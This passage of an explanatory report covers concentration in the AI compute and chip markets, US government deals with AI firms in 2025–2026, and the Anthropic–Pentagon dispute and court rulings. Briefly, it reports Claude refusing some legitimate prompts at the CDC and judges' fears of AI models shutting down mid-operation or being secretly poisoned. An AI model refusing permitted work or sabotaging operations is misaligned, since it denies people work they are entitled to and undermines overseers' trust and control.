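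Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20 percent of the world's AI compute and their share kept growing by 33 percent a year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. But once the leading developers were using most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own each year only if total spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled annually. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks it could grow that fast only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

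Skilled researchers are also scarce. When Meta fell behind in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages. Rich companies can outbid universities and start-ups for these researchers, but staff can leave and take what they know with them, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. The United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, although China trains close to half of the world's best, according to Segal.

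Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers also invest in one another. Microsoft and Nvidia have put money into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have put money into Anthropic. Some of this money returns to the investors when the developers pay for chips and cloud services. Anthropic has committed to buy about $400 billion of computing that involves Google's chips, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Google therefore makes money from Anthropic's success even when Anthropic wins customers from Google's own models. These arrangements have helped new developers grow quickly, but they also mean that a start-up looking for chips and capital may have to ask companies that already have a stake in its competitors.

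### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. American competition authorities call a market "highly concentrated" if it scores above 1,800.

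If Nvidia has 83 percent of AI chip sales, the index is at least 83², or 6,889. The other firms can add at most 289, if a single company has the remaining 17 percent. Calculating the index from Nvidia's share of computing power gives a lower figure, but it is still twice the threshold.

| What is divided | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | 100² | 10,000 |
| Contract chipmaking, by revenue | 72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² | At least 5,320 |
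| AI chips, by sales value | 83² | At least 6,889 |
| AI chips, by computing power | 60² | At least 3,600 |
| AI compute, by owner | 25² + 10² + 3 × 12² | About 1,160, plus small owners |
| AI compute, by country | 75² + 15² | At least 5,850 |

The row for owners of compute uses Epoch AI's estimates. Google has about 25 percent, Meta has about 10, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together have about 36, which the calculation divides equally among them. Stead and Hobbs describe a more concentrated market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of compute. If those three shared two thirds equally, they would add about 1,480 to the index. But two thirds looks too high, because Epoch AI's figures give them only about 61 percent even with Oracle included. Under either estimate, the leading firms' shares are not enough to bring the index to 1,800.

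The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. The five frontier developers score about 2,220 if the market is only the compute they use, but they contribute only about 325 to the score if it is all the AI compute in operation. The first figure is more relevant to a government that wants to know who could train the next frontier model, while the second is more relevant to a hospital that only needs some computing power.

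The index also does not show whether firms rely on the same supplier. Marciniak warns that several competing models may all run on one company's cloud or chips. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so if customers moved from Nvidia to the other three, the index for AI chips would fall but customers would depend on TSMC as much as before. The index does not measure how long it would take to replace a supplier either. A customer might change AI models within weeks, but building a competitor to ASML could take many years.

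The last row of the table matters for concentration of political power, although nobody designed the index to compare countries. How concentrated ownership of compute looks depends on how much control a state has over its companies. It looks fairly dispersed if Amazon, Google and Microsoft are separate actors, but highly concentrated if the American government can direct all of them.

### Evidence of competition

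No frontier developer has a secure lead. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 overlap so much that either company could have had more. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI but was catching up in revenue. xAI had built some of the largest data centres in the world but rented one to Anthropic, so owning a lot of compute evidently does not guarantee customers.

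Open-weight models give people an alternative to the leading companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models, which only their developers can run or license, by about four months. This is roughly the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For most ordinary work, a model four months behind the best would be good enough. A company that downloads an open-weight model avoids the fixed cost of training, but it must still pay for the chips to run it, and it depends on some developer to pay for training the model's successor and to publish that as well.

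A given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, and developers keep finding ways to get the same results from smaller models. This makes it easier to match last year's best model, but anyone who wants to match this year's has to compete with the largest developers for chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes.

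Nvidia faces more competition than before. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller chip companies were winning over some of Nvidia's customers even before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in autumn 2026. In October OpenAI said that it planned to buy Google's chips, and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and several of them now design their own chips. In China, the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in one data centre, and American export controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to buy from Huawei.

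Nvidia's strongest challenger outside China is Google, which already owns more AI compute than anyone else, develops frontier models and runs one of the three largest clouds. If Google took half of Nvidia's sales, the chip market would be less concentrated, but Google would be powerful at more stages of the AI supply chain.

TSMC also has new competition. Intel and Samsung released the newest generation of chips, known as 2-nanometre, in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first were not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, new orders for advanced chips helped Samsung's contract chipmaking sales rise by 1.8 percent, Focus Taiwan reports, but the market grew faster, so Samsung's share fell from 6.5 to 5.9 percent.

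AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The fall lowered the companies' valuations but did not change who owned the chips and data centres. It could even increase concentration, because developers that rely on investors' money would find it harder to pay for compute, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon can draw on profits from other businesses. Those profits are limited, since the largest cloud companies already spend most of what they earn from their operations on data centres and chips. But if some owners had to sell chips or data centres, the buyers would probably be whichever large companies still had cash.

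## What the United States government and AI companies exchange

American AI companies need export licences, quick permits and help in trade disputes, which the federal government can grant or withhold. Federal officials want AI systems that the government cannot build itself. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) dispute the common view that states and companies only fight for control. They sort dealings between the two into four types, according to which side acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. A single deal can be hard to classify because it may both strengthen and weaken the other side. In August 2025, for example, the government paid the American chipmaker Intel $8.9 billion for about a tenth of the company, which gave Intel cash but made it less independent. When assessing such a deal, it helps to ask what each side gave and what it would have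 had otherwise.

### What each side provides

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion by May 2026. The contract money alone therefore gives the Pentagon little leverage over a company of that size.

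Land and electricity matter more. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the current amount. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to open federal land to data centres and to speed up permits for large ones, including those costing at least $500 million. In January 2026 he put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those imported for American data centres, according to Fintool's *Trump Signs 25% AI Chip Tariff* (2026). The exemption saves the buyer $6,250 on a $25,000 chip.

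The government also takes the companies' side abroad. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before American technology companies were due to pay about $2 billion.

In return, companies give the government early access to their models. In 2026, Anthropic gave the government access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, while withholding it from the general public. Several developers also let a testing centre in the Commerce Department examine their models, so officials learn about new models in advance.

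Companies also promise investment, which presidents like to announce. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined Trump at the White House to present Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. TSMC committed an additional $100 billion to its American operations, according to Wccftech's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan & President Trump*. Some of this building would probably have happened anyway, so the announced sums overstate what the government gained. Executives can also support politicians more directly. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump.

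### Intel's shares and Nvidia's revenue

Before Trump took office, Intel had won $8.9 billion in grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. "We should get an equity stake for our money," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview that Fortune (2025) quotes. The government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of Intel, at $20.47 each. It took no board seat and no part in running the company.

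A shareholder lawsuit has since revealed how the two sides reached these terms. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's notes of a call between its finance chief and David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. The board's minutes record that the terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", but the directors approved the deal two days later.

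Trump announced that the United States had paid nothing for the shares. In a sense he was right, because the government already owed Intel the money if Intel met the conditions of its grants. Other shareholders gave up a tenth of the company for cash it was expecting anyway. The shareholder who sued, Richard Paisner, calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

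The government's shares were worth about $61 billion at Intel's record close on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). Even the lower figure is 2.7 times the value of the grants. But chip shares generally had risen since 2025, so the profit is poor evidence that government ownership helped Intel.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD also agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*. Weeks later Nvidia's finance chief had still seen no regulation putting the deal into effect, Crouse (2025) reported in *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*.

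American law forbids taxes on exports, so the administration found another way to take a share of sales of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip that Trump later allowed into China. Stocktwits' *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review* explains that chips made in Taiwan would pass through the United States for a security check so that the government could collect its share as an import charge. The tariff of January 2026 set that charge at 25 percent. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) describes the tariff as largely a condition for letting Nvidia sell to China.

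The government's earnings from these sales depend on how many chips China buys, and Nvidia's sales there had been shrinking. The payment is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of an export licence, which is to stop sales that would endanger national security, because a fee doesn't make a dangerous sale safe. The administration's defenders answer that selling China some American chips keeps Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on Asia in his first term, told Congress that allowing the sales was the "wrong track" and would hurt the United States in the AI race.

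By June 2026 the administration held stakes or similar rights in roughly 20 companies, including mining and quantum computing firms, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato's Scott Lincicome calls the Intel deal plain coercion and worries that companies now base their decisions on what is politically necessary. His comments appear in 凤凰网's *“不要以为这是谈判”，美媒曝光特朗普政府入股英特尔内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of *WIRED* reporting. In the same article, a former Commerce Department official says that jobs and American competitiveness used to matter in such deals, but the administration now cares chiefly about whether a company will pay the government in cash.

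### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been suggesting something similar to officials since early 2025. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a public fund. He based the idea on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend.

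None of the other companies had indicated they would join. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out", although Anthropic has supported investment accounts for the public, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 2 June would go much further, imposing a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and promised every American $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that comes to $340 billion a year, or just under 5 percent of the fund. On the same assumptions, a 5 percent stake in the same companies would pay each person about $100 a year, and a 5 percent stake in OpenAI alone would pay about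 $6.

Neither plan appears to have moved beyond a proposal. The government's stake in Intel drew on an existing law, but Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that a deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress. Meanwhile, a stake may be getting more expensive. By late September, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make 5 percent worth about $70 billion.

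David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and still advises him informally, attacked public ownership. He wrote that nationalising AI would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward", according to Lichtenberg. Sacks feared a Chinese-style system for scoring citizens. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* attributes his objection partly to worry about what Democrats would do with the shares. Sacks has himself moved between technology investing and the White House, which is an example of the closeness he warns about.

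### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Suppose the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and safety officials wanted to delay its next model. If the delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. That is small next to a federal budget of around $7 trillion, but it could matter a lot to a president who boasts about the profits, as Trump did when he said of the Intel deal that he "should be a stockbroker".

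The government already gains when AI companies do well, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. That tax also applies to OpenAI's competitors, so it gives officials no reason to favour OpenAI. Owning a stake in only one company gives them a reason to favour that company over its rivals. Altman's plan for equal stakes in every leading developer would remove most of the temptation to favour one of them, but officials would still have a reason to protect those developers from restrictions and from new competitors in which the public had no stake.

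An independent fund with no vote and no contact with regulators would reduce the conflict. But Sanders most wants the public to have a say in how the companies behave, and such a fund would not provide that. If the fund does vote, whoever appoints its managers gains influence over several of the world's most powerful companies.

The case for public ownership is still reasonable, because AI could shift income from workers to the owners of AI companies, and shares would give everyone a part of the gains. Shares can also rise in value for years while a company reports losses and pays little income tax. OpenAI's internal documents project losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Critics see those losses as a reason not to own shares, since a government that owns part of a failing company may feel pressure to rescue it. Some would rather tax AI companies' income or the use of their models,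 which can raise money without making the government an owner but gives the public no shareholder vote.

The government can influence a company without owning any of it. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 after allegations about his private life raised security concerns. Trump joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for his return, according to a report cited by Mollman in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, and hours later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said that it had relied on input from senior officials in concluding that his return posed no national security risk. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump welcomed the decision in a statement that also told Nvidia to continue its internal inquiry into whether it had obeyed export controls. When Trump argued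 for Huang's return, federal investigators were still examining Nvidia's business practices, and his administration was collecting money from the company's Chinese sales.

### How the rules of 2026 took shape

Because of Mythos, many officials came to believe that they should see powerful models before the public did. They spent weeks drafting an executive order under which developers could submit such models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump was to sign it on 21 May, but he postponed the signing while executives were travelling to the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump to object. Sacks had earlier said that he would not oppose the plan, but he then argued that voluntary review would work like a licence and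 that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

The callers disagreed with many of Trump's voters. In a poll of Republicans by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release. The government was also divided. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to run the tests, and the president's chief of staff publicly rebuked his chief economic adviser for suggesting that AI models should need approval the way drugs do.

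Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, using tests that may be secret.

On 4 August officials presented the resulting framework to the leading companies at the White House. The administration did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the meeting said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. Developers of open-weight models would therefore avoid a review,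 but customers may come to prefer models that the government seems to have approved.

Trump, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes its standards as voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

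| Measure | What it asks of companies | Whom it legally obliges |
|---|---|---|
| May draft, never signed | Submit top models up to 90 days before release | Nobody |
| Order of 2 June | Submit them up to 30 days before release | Federal officials, who had to write a framework |
| August framework | The same, with limits on staff access during review | No company, on the reported terms |
| Accord of 29 September | Four layers of controls and auditing | Nobody |

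A company could still find it risky to decline a voluntary review, because officials had other ways to hurt it. In late June OpenAI delayed the full release of its model GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Anthropic had just spent most of that month with two models switched off under an export directive. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", much as Sacks had feared. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected to the secrecy because the public cannot tell whether companies are following rules it has never seen.

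### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their owners spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, partly against one another. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. Meta set aside $65 million, mainly for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI regulation. These sums date from well before the vote, so they are not final totals.

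Google co-founder Sergey Brin spent $102 million fighting California's Proposition 40, a ballot measure, according to Fortune. That is about as much as Leading the Future's backers first committed for the whole country.

The influence of such money is hard to measure. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, so a favourable vote after a donation is weak evidence that the donation changed it. A large fund may also influence candidates it never spends against, because they know that it could, and spending records would not show that effect. But Anthropic's donation at least gave candidates who favoured regulation some hope of support from within the industry, even though the opposing fund had more than five times as much.

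### Capture, bargaining or industrial policy

Economists say that an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. The Intel deal doesn't look like capture, because a captured Commerce Department would have paid Intel its grants and asked for nothing in return. Nvidia would presumably also have preferred to sell to China without handing over part of its revenue.

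The postponed order is better evidence of capture. A few phone calls from people with large interests in AI undid weeks of work by officials. But the industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted the order. The men who prevailed could reach the president directly, and one of them no longer held his government post.

The CHIPS Act began as ordinary industrial policy, in which a government supports an industry for a public purpose and on published terms. Such a policy can include public ownership. In 2009 the government took about 60 percent of General Motors to save it from collapse, and sold its last shares by the end of 2013. But the government demanded shares in Intel after awarding the company's grants, and a government lawyer hinted at punishment if Intel refused.

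Bargaining explains more of what happened, as long as it includes bargaining under threat. Intel needed cash and customers, and it gave up a 10% stake in the company. The leading AI developers had models that the government wanted, and they got rules that are not legally binding. A simpler explanation, though, is that Trump likes deals that bring in money and dislikes regulation, so he might have chosen the same outcomes whatever each company had to offer.

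More evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If the explanation is industrial policy, published criteria should predict which companies get licences, permits and quick reviews. If it is capture, donors and well-connected companies should do better than others whose products carry the same risk. If it is bargaining, the government should treat a company differently when that company gains or loses something the government needs.

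In spring 2026 the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but it did not look as closely at OpenAI's wider distribution of GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests by the British government. This looks like favouritism, since OpenAI's president was a major donor to Trump's cause and Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon. However, Mythos was the first model of its kind and somewhat stronger, and within weeks the government was holding back OpenAI's next model as well. Publishing the August framework and the reasons for each decision would make such comparisons far more reliable, as would more internal records like Intel's, which became public only because a shareholder sued.

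## How the United States government can command AI companies, and how far they can refuse

Officials can influence an AI company by offering it contracts and permits or by threatening it. Federal law lets them set contract terms, declare a supplier a security risk, compel a company to fill orders, restrict exports, and investigate companies that may have misled consumers. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, the government used or threatened to use all of these powers against Anthropic, which resisted in some cases and complied in others. Its experience is the best evidence so far of how much a frontier AI company can refuse.

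### The legal levers

The government's mildest power is to set terms for what it buys, as any large customer can. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use" of the product, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the most detailed public account of the Anthropic dispute. A supplier that objects can decline the contract. The government can also end most contracts at any time if it pays for the work already done. It can bar a supplier it considers dishonest or incompetent from federal work, usually for no more than three years, but it normally has to give its reasons and hear the supplier's reply.

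A supply-chain-risk designation is much harsher, and two statutes provide for it. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers would slip malicious code into military computers. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or weapons, or secretly build harmful features into it. The defense secretary can exclude a risky supplier from those systems without warning. But he must first consult his officials, determine in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. He cannot stop contractors from using the supplier's products in their other work.

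The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018. The head of any federal agency can use it, and it covers information technology more generally. It refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the supplier does not have to be an adversary. An agency normally has to notify the supplier and consider its response before acting, but can skip this step for urgent national security reasons.

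The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's. In 2020 President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. However, the regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's usual terms of sale. An AI company could argue that its restrictions on use are among those terms, so it is unclear whether the Act could make the company drop them.

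The government can act faster through export controls. The Commerce Department can write to a company and require it to get a licence before exporting a particular product. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company has fewer ways to contest an export directive than a supply-chain-risk designation.

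The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and testimony. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic expected possible changes to how it designs its models. Such investigations often end in a settlement that binds the company for 20 years, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking one. Somebody should check AI companies' claims about safety, but Trump's dismissal of the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025 makes it harder to be confident that the agency chooses its targets independently of him.

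### The demand for all lawful uses

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, from March 2025, used a special version called Claude Gov. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

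In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

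On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that national security depended on it.

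Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

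Hegseth's boycott could have hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of government sales. Amazon and Google each own at least a tenth of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and supply most of its computing power. Both also sell cloud services to the military, so the order, taken literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority for the order.

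Agencies obeyed within hours. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. On 2 March, Michael wrote a memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Yet on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

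### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under both statutes. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
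| Emergency ruling | 26 March: judge suspended all three | 8 April: court refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government had appealed the March ruling, but both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. The government's entire justification was the four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, because it can neither reach nor alter Claude once the model is running on a Pentagon system. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before using it. The government then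 argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

The government was left arguing that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin examined why and found that officials kept citing the company's public statements. Michael's memorandum, for example, complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. Hegseth had also broken section 3252, because the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, instead of the under secretary for intelligence, and because Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered.

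Lin found that Anthropic had not proved its claim that the president has no power to order agencies to stop using a company's products. Her ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI purchases during a war (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

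At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The two formed the majority in September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Trump appointed both judges. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, so the division was not simply partisan.

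The different wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement. Lin asked whether Anthropic was an adversary likely to commit sabotage, while section 4713 does not require an adversary. The majority was also concerned that a model can refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, even if nobody intends sabotage. The commercial version of Claude had already refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. But this is a weak argument for punishing Anthropic over its contract, because the two disputed limits were only contract terms, and deleting them would not have made Claude any less likely to refuse.

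The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of what the company said, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The ultimatum supports this view, since Hegseth threatened the designation only if Anthropic rejected his terms. Lin countered that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and raised the possibility of a supply-chain risk only after newspapers reported the dispute. The motives may well have been mixed. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to stop the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

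Lin's ruling for Anthropic did not restore Claude's standing at the Pentagon, because the section 4713 designation remained in force. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company can therefore lose more business than a designation prohibits, since a cautious contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude than to keep it away from military work.

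By mid-November the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September decision may not last.

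### The June shutdown and GPT-5.6

While the lawsuits continued, the government used export controls against Anthropic and got results much faster. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a directive barred foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5, a related model that was more restricted. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the directive on 30 June.

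A rule about foreigners could have this effect because an online service usually knows a customer's email address and payment details but not their citizenship. An American company that pays for Claude may also have foreign employees, as AI developers do. Checking every user's nationality would take time, and a mistake could violate export law. Anthropic could avoid that risk immediately only by shutting the models down.

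The shutdown lasted 18 days. A court can act about as quickly in an emergency, since Lin took 17 days to suspend the February orders, but her final ruling took more than five months and the D.C. Circuit's took more than six. Even a company that expects to win may prefer to comply and negotiate, because losing access to a new model for a few weeks is expensive when competitors are selling theirs, and the model may be out of date by the time a court reaches a final judgment.

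The government delayed GPT-5.6 in late June without a directive, because OpenAI agreed to a restricted release when asked. OpenAI may have thought the review was sensible, since it had supported an even longer review period in May. But it also knew that Lutnick, who had reportedly warned it to wait, runs the department that handles export licences. It knew too that its closest competitor's best models were switched off, or had been until very recently. An informal request is hard to challenge in court because there is no order to contest. The public also learns less about the government's reasons than it would from a lawsuit.

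### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic. Voters choose the president and Congress, who are responsible for wars and can lose office over them, but nobody elected Amodei. Companies that make aircraft don't choose the military's targets. If the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons is too permissive, Congress can change it for every supplier at once. If companies set the limits instead, the rules of war could depend on which company won a contract and who ran it.

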